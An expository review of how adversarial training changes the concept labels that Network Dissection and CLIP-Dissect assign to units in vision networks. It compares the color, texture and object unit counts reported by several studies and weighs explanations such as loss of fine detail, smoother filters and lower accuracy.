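# Concept Labels for Individual Units in Adversarially Trained Vision Networks

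## How networks are made robust and how their units get concept labels

Convolutional neural networks learn to recognize images from labelled examples, and many of their internal parts, called units, respond to things people have words for. One unit may become active on dogs and another on striped surfaces, although nobody programmed either to do so. Researchers try to label each unit with such a word and count how many units get one. An attacker can make these networks name the wrong object by altering an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to such attacks. It is not obvious whether networks trained this way contain more or fewer units that match human concepts, because researchers tend to find fewer object detectors in them, but images synthesized from them look cleaner to people.

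A unit is one output channel of a convolutional layer, treated as a single detector (some papers say neuron or channel). The layer has a small filter for each unit. The network slides this filter across the layer's input and records how well the local pattern fits at every position, which produces a grid of numbers called an activation map. High values in the upper left of the map mean that the unit's pattern occurs in the upper left of the image. AlexNet, an early network that appears in many labelling studies, has 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, while later networks have thousands.

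### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed, within a fixed limit, so that a network misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of the image classifier GoogLeNet by raising or lowering every pixel value in an image by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

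Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. If an attacker shifts each input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε*mn*. Each shift is too small to see, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has many inputs.

The limit ε (epsilon) has to be paired with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the L-infinity norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three color channels, with values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity limit of 4/255 lets the attacker change all 150,528 values by 4/255, which is an L2 distance of about 6.1. An L2 limit of 3 rules out that change but lets the attacker turn nine values from 0 to 1,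 which the L-infinity limit rules out. Neither limit fully captures what people perceive as a small change. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, calls the norm ball, the set of all images within ε of the original, "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

Standard training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

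$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *xᵢ* for one of the *N* training images, *yᵢ* for its correct label, *L* for the loss, and δ for a change from the set 𝒮 of changes that the limit allows. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under that change. When ε is zero, no change is allowed and the formula reduces to standard training.

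Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. For an L-infinity limit, the method works as follows.

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it makes the network's error worse.
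3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the worse direction.
4. If the result lies outside the limit, project it back to the nearest permitted image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The training program then updates the weights using the attacked image instead of the original. When the same image reappears, the program builds a new attack against the current network. For CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues built each attack in 7 steps of size 2 within an ε of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

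The number of attack steps used in training matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits against a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, and cut its error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also noted that the trained network's weights looked more localized and interpretable, an early form of the claim about cleaner features. But when Mądry and colleagues later trained networks on one-step attacks with a large ε, the networks fitted that narrow family of images and showed no resistance to the multi-step attack.

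The evidence that the multi-step attack is strong enough to stand in for the true maximum is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. There could still be a rare, much worse change that gradients do not lead to. Danskin's theorem would justify updating the weights at the worst-case image, but its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks. In practice, the loss on attacked images still falls steadily during training.

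On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes, the usual recipe takes less computation. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) describes a public family of networks trained with three attack steps of size 2ε/3, at L2 limits from 0.01 to 5 and L-infinity limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The 50-layer network ResNet-50 classifies 75.8% of them correctly after standard training, 62.8% after training at an L2 limit of 3, and 63.9% at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. If a robust network and a standard one of the same design differ in their concept labels, the difference could therefore come from either robustness or accuracy. The four ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which include vision transformers as well as convolutional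 designs, were also trained with three-step projected gradient descent, at a limit of 4/255.

### Network Dissection

For years, researchers identified what a unit responds to by looking at the image patches that activate it most and writing down what they have in common. This is slow, and the result depends on who is looking. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this judgment with a measurement. It treats each unit as if it were outlining a concept in an image and scores how well the outline fits.

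This requires images already marked with where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a set of such images, from five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colors. Most object and part labels mark individual pixels, while scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A program assigned each pixel one of eleven color names. One pixel can carry several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is uneven. Broden has 584 object classes but only 32 materials, and it averages 59,250 sample images per color but only 38 per scene.

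The scoring of a unit *k* then proceeds in six steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and store the unit's activation map. The network needs no further training.
2. Find the threshold *T* that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, taken over all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map, which is much coarser than the image, to the resolution of the marked regions. Bilinear interpolation fills in the new points with weighted averages of their neighbors.
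4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches *T*. Call this active region *M*.
5. For each concept *c*, compare *M* with the region *L* that carries the concept's label, and compute intersection over union (IoU) across the whole set:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a concept detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

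In step 5 the sums run over the images before the division. A unit that outlines dogs perfectly in ten pictures and fires on carpets in a thousand others therefore scores badly for "dog", however convincing its ten best pictures look. (The sums leave out images that have no label of the concept's category, since the source collections did not all mark the same kinds of thing.)

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000,000 pixels over the whole set, the label "dog" covers 800,000 pixels, and the two regions overlap on 120,000. The union is 1,000,000 + 800,000 − 120,000 = 1,680,000 pixels, so the IoU is 120,000 / 1,680,000, or about 0.071. This passes the threshold, and the unit counts as a dog detector if no other concept scores higher. Only 12% of its active area lies on dogs, and it covers only 15% of the dog pixels. An overlap of about 69,000 pixels would have been enough to pass. The label is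 best read as "matches dogs better than any other Broden concept, and better than a low threshold". Many units score well above the threshold. On the project page for the method, Bau and colleagues show selected units with scores from 0.058 to 0.293.

Because the 0.5% threshold is set relative to each unit's own range, every unit has an active region of roughly the same total size, whether its activations are strong or weak. This makes units comparable across networks, but it also limits the IoU for concepts that cover a much larger area than the active region. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels and a unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05 even when every active pixel falls on the concept.

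The 0.04 cutoff is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank by that number. They tested no adversarially trained networks, so the ranking of robust against standard networks may still depend on the cutoff.

The procedure gives both the number of detectors, which counts every unit that passes, and the number of unique detectors, which counts the distinct concepts among their labels. If forty units in a layer all match "dog", they add forty to the first total and one to the second. Bau and colleagues prefer the second for measuring how much a layer covers. The two totals also change differently as a layer grows. Widening AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units raised both, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. If a paper reports only one total, readers may not be able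 to tell whether a network lost concepts or only duplicate detectors.

Three AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors. But adding batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations during training, lowered the number considerably, even though accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. A fair test of adversarial training must therefore keep the architecture and the rest of the training procedure fixed.

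Bau and colleagues tested the labels by showing raters fifteen highlighted patches per unit and asking whether a phrase described most of them. For the 194 of 256 conv5 units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. In any layer, a unit that responds perfectly to a concept missing from Broden gets no label.

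IoU has done better in testing than most alternative measures. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 measures of how well a label describes a unit. Their motivating example is a unit that is active on exactly the pets in a set of six animal pictures. If labels are scored by the share of active images that show the concept, "animal" does as well as "pet", because all pets are animals. If they are scored by the share of concept images that activate the unit, "dog" does as well as "pet". IoU gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal". The paper generalizes this example into two tests, which check whether the score falls when half of a concept's labels are deleted at random and when wrong labels are added. IoU was one of five measures to pass both. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing is a minimum requirement. The tests also assess only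 the formula, not the 0.04 cutoff or Broden's vocabulary.

### Why researchers look at single units

Labeling individual units assumes that each unit is meaningful on its own. At each position in an image, the 256 units of conv5 produce 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. A concept could correspond to any direction in that space, and an influential earlier finding was that individual units were no more meaningful than random mixtures of them. If so, a unit's label would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

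Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes of conv5, a 256-dimensional layer in an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene. They applied a random rotation *Q* and ran Network Dissection on the rotated layer, in which each "unit" is a weighted mixture of all the original units. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and with partial rotations the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. If concepts lay in most directions, rotation should have changed which concepts the units matched but left the number of concepts about the same.

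The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer can reverse it and compute exactly what it did before. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked that a network can learn from rotated features. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet trained to classify 365 scene types and retrained the upper ones. The network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They repeated the full rotation ten times on this network and on one trained on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both.

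The axes that a network learns are therefore special, at least for the concepts in Broden, which is the reason for studying single units. Two networks can also classify equally well while differing greatly in how many units match a concept, so the count can't be inferred from accuracy. A lower count need not mean that a network has lost a concept, because the information may still be spread over directions that no single unit lines up with.

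The axes probably matter because the network treats them differently from other directions. After each convolution, it usually applies a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each unit separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

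### CLIP-Dissect

Broden required a great deal of human annotation, and its vocabulary is fixed. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids both problems by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts that can score how well any image fits any text. First, CLIP scores every image in a collection against every word in a list. Next, the network under study processes the same images, and the method records the average of the unit's activation map for each one. Finally, the method gives the unit the word whose pattern of scores across the images is most similar to the unit's pattern of activations.

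Plain cosine similarity works poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng instead use a measure based on mutual information that concentrates on highly activating images. The images need no marked regions, and users can supply any list of concepts; the default is the 20,000 most common English words. Labelling five layers of ResNet-50 takes about four minutes.

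Each unit in a network's final layer stands for one class, so its correct label is known. On 267 such units of a scene classifier, using Broden's images and concepts, Oikarinen and Weng found the exact class name for 58%, against 44% for Network Dissection. For 500 randomly chosen units, they judged the descriptions a good match 65.5% of the time on average. Averaging the activation map discards the location of the activity, so a unit that responds to grass and one that responds to the cows standing on it can look alike. The method sometimes gives a high-level word where a low-level one would do. It also assigns a word to every unit, so counting detectors again requires a cutoff. CLIP's errors carry over into the labels.

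### Polysemantic units, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, and a monosemantic unit to one. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that changing a polysemantic unit's activation must also affect the network's behavior on each of those things. Bau and colleagues had earlier found possible examples in GoogLeNet, including a unit that was active on both white ellipsoids and jets. Because Network Dissection keeps only the best label, it can conceal such mixtures. Suppose a unit has 1,000,000 active pixels, half on dogs and half on car wheels, and "dog" again covers 800,000 pixels. The IoU for "dog" is 500,000 / 1,300,000, or about 0.38, which is higher than for any of the showcased units on the project page, even though half of the unit's active pixels are not on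 dogs. Network Dissection also does not count a perfectly monosemantic unit as a concept detector if the thing it responds to is outside Broden. The number of concept detectors could therefore rise while the number of monosemantic units falls, or the reverse.

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so one active feature also registers at about 0.31 of its strength on each neighbor. This interference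 is tolerable as long as few features occur at once. With more features than units, some units must take part in representing several features. It is less certain whether large networks work this way. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling such overlapping features apart. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. An encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of feature values *z*, and a decoder *D* rebuilds *h* from that list. Training minimizes

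$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations and the second, weighted by λ, pushes most feature values to zero. Each activation then becomes a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The technique came to prominence on language models, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies it to image encoders and image generators. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a dictionary feature as one more kind of unit that a label can describe. How monosemantic these features are remains a matter for measurement: *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no concept labels at all. The dictionaries also have faults of their own. Barez and colleagues list features that duplicate or absorb one another, and others that may play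 no causal role in the network they are meant to describe.

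## Counts of concept detectors on ordinary images

Two studies have compared the concept labels of robust and standard networks on ordinary images, which no attacker has altered. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) applied Network Dissection to three pairs of ImageNet networks. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) applied CLIP-Dissect to networks trained on CIFAR10. In both studies, the robust networks have more units labelled with colors and fewer labelled with objects. Neither study establishes that robust networks have fewer labelled units in total, and the cause of the difference in labels is still unknown.

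### Three pairs of ImageNet networks

Chen and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They downloaded the standard networks from the PyTorch library and trained the robust ones themselves for 90 epochs (passes through the training images), using an L2 limit of 3 and seven-step attacks with a step size of 0.5. The two networks in a pair therefore share an architecture but may differ in other training details. This is a weakness because other choices, such as batch normalization, also affect the counts.

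Chen and colleagues then ran Network Dissection on five layers of AlexNet, twelve of GoogLeNet and five of ResNet-50, using a version of Broden with about 1,400 concepts. The lower rows of the table show the change from the standard network to the robust one, or only the direction of the change where they report no percentage.

| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units tested | 1,152 | 5,808 | 3,904 |
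| Accuracy on ordinary images, standard | 56.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images, robust | 39.8% | 43.6% | 57.9% |
| Accuracy on attacked images, standard | 0.18% | 0.08% | 0.35% |
| Accuracy on attacked images, robust | 22.3% | 31.2% | 36.1% |
| Color units | +117% | +102% | more |
| Texture units | +7% | +34% | more |
| Object units | −28% | −20% | fewer |
| Part units | fewer | −26% | fewer |
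| Share of all units that moved to low-level labels | about 11% | about 15% | about 10% |

The percentages for colors are large partly because standard networks have few color units (127 of 3,904 units in the standard ResNet-50). The last row gives a better idea of the size of the change. Between a tenth and a seventh of the units have a color or texture label in the robust network instead of an object, part or other high-level label.

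The labels also changed within the object category. The robust AlexNet has 30 fewer dog units than the standard one, 13 fewer cat units and 11 fewer person units, but 40 more sky units and 12 more ceiling units. Sky and ceiling count as objects in Broden, although both are mostly large, even surfaces. These gains almost offset the losses in dog, cat and person units, so the 28% fall in object units understates the loss of units for things with a distinctive form. The robust AlexNet also has many more texture units for simple, regular patterns such as "striped" and "banded".

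The differences are largest in the higher layers. In AlexNet, the gap in object and color units widens toward conv4 and conv5, and Chen and colleagues saw similar trends in the other two architectures. One likely reason is that the early layers have few object detectors to lose. In standard AlexNets, Bau and colleagues found mostly colors and textures in the first two layers, and more object and part detectors in conv5. Chen and colleagues also point out that higher layers are more specialized for the training task.

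### Whether the total number of detectors fell

The total can fall only if some units have no label, as happens under the 0.04 cutoff. Chen and colleagues write that they follow Bau and colleagues in giving each unit the concept with the highest IoU, but they mention no cutoff for these labels. They do state a cutoff of 0.01 for a separate measure, the number of concepts each unit matches. If they applied no cutoff to the labels, every unit has a label in both networks. The total for AlexNet is then 1,152 however the network was trained, and any increase in one category is matched by a decrease in the others.

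The published percentages fit this reading. In GoogLeNet, 15% of the units is about 870. If color units rose by 102% and texture units by 34%, adding 870 in total, the standard network must have had between 850 and 2,560 of them. If object units fell by 20% and part units by 26%, losing 870 in total, it must have had between 3,350 and 4,350 of those. Together that makes between 4,200 and 6,900 units, a range that includes the 5,808 tested. The estimate is rough because it ignores scenes and materials, but a 0.04 cutoff would probably have left far fewer labelled units. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critical review of such methods, notes that even in ResNet, which had the most detectors in Bau and colleagues' tests, only a small fraction of units pass 0.04 for any concept.

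If most of the labels are weak, they may also be biased toward certain categories. Suppose a unit matches nothing in Broden and is active on a random 0.5% of all pixels. With eleven color names, an average color covers about 9% of the pixels, so the unit's IoU with that color is about 0.0048 by chance. Its IoU with an object that covers 0.1% of the pixels is only about 0.0008. Without a cutoff, the unit gets the label of something that covers a large area, such as a color or the sky. Such labels became more common in the robust networks, so some of the new color and sky units may simply have stopped matching anything well.

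Chen and colleagues' figures are good evidence that labels moved from high-level to low-level categories, but they cannot show whether a robust network has fewer concept detectors by Bau and colleagues' definition. The IoU scores of the relabelled units would settle that question, but Chen and colleagues give scores for only a few examples. A unit labelled "banded" in the robust AlexNet scores 0.0409, and two texture units in the standard AlexNet score 0.0568 and 0.0542.

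### A CIFAR10 network followed through training

Khan and colleagues did use a cutoff. Their tool, Concept-Monitor, labels a network's units at successive points in training to show when concepts appear. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, for 40 epochs with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and trained a standard network with the same settings but without attacks. The matched settings make this a cleaner comparison than one between downloaded networks. The standard network correctly classifies 94.3% of ordinary test images and almost no attacked ones. The robust network correctly classifies 83.4% of the ordinary images and 50.0% of the attacked ones.

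Khan and colleagues labeled the units using CLIP-Dissect with Broden's images, and used Broden's concepts as the word list. A unit counts as interpretable only if its similarity to the best word exceeds a threshold, so the total can rise or fall. The table gives their counts for layer4, the last group of convolutional layers, at the end of training.

| Label | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
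| Any color | 2 | 30 |
| Dog | 15 | 1 |
| Car | 11 | 3 |
| Cat | 10 | 3 |

The robust network also has fewer object, scene and part units. Khan and colleagues say that the pattern held across several trained networks, though they show only one pair. Early in training, units in the two networks have similar labels, but the labels begin to diverge after epoch 5. By epoch 10 the standard network has many units for the classes it must recognize, while the robust network still relies on colors.

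It is hard to tell whether the total fell, because Khan and colleagues show the category totals only as bars in a chart. In the four counts they print, the changes nearly cancel, with 28 more color units in the robust network and 29 fewer units for dogs, cars and cats combined. These counts are more consistent with a shift between categories than with a large overall loss, but they cover only part of the layer, so the total could still have risen or fallen.

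The counts also show that a network can lose detectors without losing unique detectors. The robust network lost 14 of 15 dog units, but the remaining one keeps "dog" on its list of concepts. It also lost car and cat units but kept at least one for each. Neither study reports the number of unique detectors per layer, so it is unknown how many concepts disappeared altogether.

The rise in color units is easier to trust here than in the ImageNet networks, because a unit that matches nothing well should fall below the threshold and get no label. Network Dissection without a cutoff would label it anyway. The exact counts still depend on the threshold. Khan and colleagues varied it for a different network, a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of places, and found that the number of labelled units changed but later layers still had the more complex concepts. At very high thresholds, some layers had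 no labelled units. They did not report the same check for the comparison of robust and standard networks.

### Labelling a CIFAR10 network with Broden images

Broden is a poor match for a network trained on CIFAR10. The network was trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one animal or vehicle, while Broden consists mostly of much bigger photographs of rooms, streets and landscapes, with many objects in each. Shrinking these photographs to 32 pixels destroys small objects, and using them at a larger size presents objects at a scale absent from the training data. Classifying CIFAR10 images also doesn't require recognizing kitchens or staircases, so a low number of scene units is weak evidence about the effects of adversarial training.

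Both networks received the same Broden images, so the mismatch between Broden and CIFAR10 alone does not explain the difference between them. CLIP-Dissect still found 15 dog units in the standard network despite that mismatch. But the two networks may respond differently to unfamiliar pictures. A unit in the robust network could respond reliably to CIFAR10 dogs but weakly to dogs in cluttered photographs, and CLIP-Dissect would then miss it. Colors look much the same in both collections, which would favor color labels. Relabelling both networks with CIFAR10's test images would be a simple check.

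*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied both labelling methods to the same kind of task and repeated the labelling on resampled sets of images. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied and more abstract labels, including "fostering" and "bibliographic", while Network Dissection gave more concrete labels that changed less from sample to sample. Khan and colleagues limited CLIP-Dissect to Broden's vocabulary, which rules out the most abstract words. Even so, the sizes of the shifts in the two studies are not comparable, because the method, images, attack limit and treatment of weak matches all differ. Both studies found a shift toward more colors and fewer animals and other complex objects.

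### Fine detail that attacks can alter

Khan and colleagues suggest that objects, scenes and parts often depend on fine patterns that a small attack can disturb, while colors are more resilient. A dog unit that responds to fur may be one example. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can scramble the fine pattern of the fur without a person noticing, but cannot change the dog's color from brown to blue. If training penalizes the network whenever such a unit misfires, the network should rely on it less.

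There is some direct evidence that robust networks ignore fine patterns. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 using sensitivity maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. One kind of map highlighted the main object for both networks, but the robust network did not respond to fine texture such as a dog's hair or an insect's wing.

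Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, tested how easily small changes to the images alter a unit's label. Without changing the network, they used projected gradient descent to alter Broden images so that a unit became less active on its own concept and more active on another, then ran Network Dissection again. In a standard VGG-16 trained on photographs of places, altering fewer than 10% of the images, within an L-infinity limit of 4/255, changed the labels of 96% of the units tested in the last convolutional layer and 52% in an early one. They could change every object, part, scene and material label they attacked, but color and texture labels were harder to change.

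This is what the explanation predicts, since the labels an attacker can easily change are mostly the ones that become rarer under adversarial training. But depth may be part of the reason. High-level labels are concentrated in the deeper layers, where small changes to an image may have more effect whatever the label. Without any attacker, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 changed 18% of the labels in the last layer and less than 1% in a middle one. Also, Srivastava and colleagues studied only standard networks, so they did not observe adversarial training removing the vulnerable units.

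Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, observed adversarial training removing features, but in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. One experiment multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that a small attack could easily swamp the weak ones. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, even at the two levels where the standard networks kept all 100. Adversarial training can therefore be enough to make a network drop features it has room for. However, the weakness was built into the data, and the experiment doesn't show that "dog" is a weak feature in photographs. Elimadi leaves open whether the effect makes real networks easier to interpret.

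Blurring gives less support to the idea that robust networks rely on coarse patterns. If they relied only on such patterns, removing fine detail should lower their accuracy less than it lowers that of standard networks. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* found that blur lowered the accuracy of both ResNet-50s and left the gap between them about the same. Chen and colleagues blurred images that both the standard and robust versions of a network had classified correctly. The standard ResNet-50 still recognized 27% of them and the robust one 29%, while for GoogLeNet the figures were 33% and 24%. Blur also weakens the edges that outline an object, and robust networks may depend on those more. The results therefore count against the simple version of the explanation, in which robust networks just do without fine detail, but they don't refute the explanation itself.

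The increase in texture units is compatible with the idea that attacks destroy fine texture. The robust AlexNet gained units for the kinds of Broden textures, such as stripes, bands and grids, that can be large and high in contrast, while fur and hair are much finer.

### Smoother filters

Chen and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, in which adversarial training makes a network's filters smoother, so they block pixel-level noise. They measure smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring weights in a filter and is lower for smoother filters.

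| Mean total variation | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that filters in robust networks are on average much smoother. This holds for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but in ResNet-50 mean roughness rose by about 9%. The labels in ResNet-50 still shifted, so the shift does not require smoother filters throughout the network. Smoother filters at the start might be enough, since the first layer of the robust ResNet-50 is smoother than that of the standard one. The average may also be a poor measure for this architecture, because many of its filters are only one position wide and have no neighboring weights to compare.

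The evidence that smooth filters block noise comes mainly from AlexNet. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the images, the first-layer activation maps of the standard AlexNet became rougher, while those of the robust AlexNet barely changed. Of the images that both networks recognized without noise, the robust AlexNet still recognized 56% under Gaussian noise, against 11% for the standard one. But smoother filters evidently do not guarantee resistance to noise, because GoogLeNet's filters also became smoother, yet its robust version recognized only 27% of the noisy images, against 56% for the standard version.

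A smooth filter in the first layer removes some information before it reaches the later layers, but this does not explain why a unit in conv5 matches the sky instead of a dog. A direct test would be to smooth the early filters of a standard network, retrain the later layers and relabel the units, but Chen and colleagues did not try this.

### The same shift without an attacker

Chen and colleagues also labelled the units of a ResNet-50 that had never trained on adversarial examples. It was trained on stylized ImageNet photographs, in which a program had replaced the surface textures with those of a randomly chosen artistic style. A cat keeps its outline in these images, but its fur no longer helps to identify it. Like the robust network, this one has more color and texture units and fewer object and part units than the standard ResNet-50. Further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs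 reduced the number of texture units and increased the number of object and part units.

So the shift also occurs without adversarial training. Both kinds of training make the natural surface detail of objects an unreliable guide to the correct answer. This supports the fine-detail explanation and suggests that many object and part labels in standard networks depend on typical surfaces, such as fur, at least as much as on shape.

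The increase in texture units is still puzzling, because both networks mostly rely on shape when shape and texture conflict. Broden's vocabulary may explain it, since it has no category for single lines, outlines or silhouettes. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such patterns. In the robust AlexNet, the first-layer unit labelled "striped" responds to edges, and the second-layer unit with that label responds to vertical bars. A unit that helps to trace an outline may therefore get a texture label because Broden has no closer label. If this is common, texture detection has increased less in the robust networks than the category counts suggest.

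### Lower accuracy as a rival explanation

The loss of accuracy from adversarial training could also explain the shift. Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points in AlexNet, 26 in GoogLeNet, 18 in ResNet-50 and 11 in the CIFAR10 network. A network that has learned less about dogs may have fewer dog units for that reason alone, and anything else that impairs training might have the same effect. GoogLeNet lost the most accuracy and had the largest shift in labels, but three pairs of networks are too few to establish a relationship. The stylized network does not help separate the two explanations because Chen and colleagues do not report its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

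Several findings link better training to more object labels. Khan and colleagues followed a standard ResNet-18 as it trained on photographs of places. Its layer4 units first detected lines, patterns and textures, and object and scene units appeared only after the first epoch. When the learning rate was fixed too high, the network reached only 3% accuracy and its units never came to detect a wide range of concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which labels units by a different method, links the more extensive training of one ResNet-50 to more object and animal labels in its later layers. Bau and colleagues also found that networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better on a new task, recognizing human actions.

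On this view, a robust network resembles a standard network that stopped learning early. The divergence after epoch 5 fits this view, because the standard network develops object detectors while the robust one continues to detect colors. But the comparison may not hold for every network. Bau and colleagues tracked conv5 of an AlexNet through training and found no sign that its units became texture or material detectors before becoming object detectors.

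Labels can also change a great deal while accuracy barely changes. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. Like robust networks, it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the usual version, but its accuracy was 49.2% instead of 50.0%. Khan and colleagues trained networks with an added term that rewards a wider range of concepts. In a ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units in layer4 fell from about 544 to 361, while accuracy rose slightly, from 49.1% to 49.3%. In a ResNet-18, the same term raised both the number of interpretable units and accuracy. Accuracy alone therefore cannot determine the labels, although the much larger accuracy losses in robust networks could still account for part of the shift.

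Khan and colleagues suggest that adversarial training removes high-level concepts and that this loss may be a significant cause of the lower accuracy. Their counts are also compatible with the reverse order of cause and effect. Labels and ability are only loosely connected, since the robust network still classifies 83% of CIFAR10 images correctly with one dog unit and three cat units in layer4. It probably represents dogs and cats mostly through combinations of other units.

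To separate robustness from accuracy, researchers would have to label robust networks that are as accurate as standard ones. Another version of the paper by Chen and colleagues includes two candidates, both ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, a method that mixes ordinary and adversarial images. They classify 77.3% and 77.0% of ordinary images correctly, slightly more than the standard network's 76.1%. On attacked images they reach 69.0% and 73.6%, about twice the accuracy of the fully robust ResNet-50. These results are high enough that they should be checked with stronger attacks. The comparison of concept categories in ResNet-50 includes neither network.

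A standard network stopped at 57.9% accuracy would also be a useful control. If its labels matched those of the robust ResNet-50, lower accuracy would be enough to explain the robust network's labels. Labelling the whole public family of robust ImageNet networks, whose attack limits (ε) start at almost zero, would show whether object units disappear gradually as ε grows, and whether they start to disappear before accuracy falls.

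### Repetitions since 2023

No preprint posted between 2024 and 2026 appears to repeat either count, on convolutional networks or on transformers. The closest, *From Colors to Classes* (2025), applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, but it studies how concepts emerge across layers, not how adversarial training changes them. The lack of a transformer count matters because the proposed explanations depend partly on architecture. Smoothness, for instance, is a property of convolutional filters, which most vision transformer layers lack. Suitable networks already exist, including the robust vision transformers tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

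## Concept labels when the images are attacked

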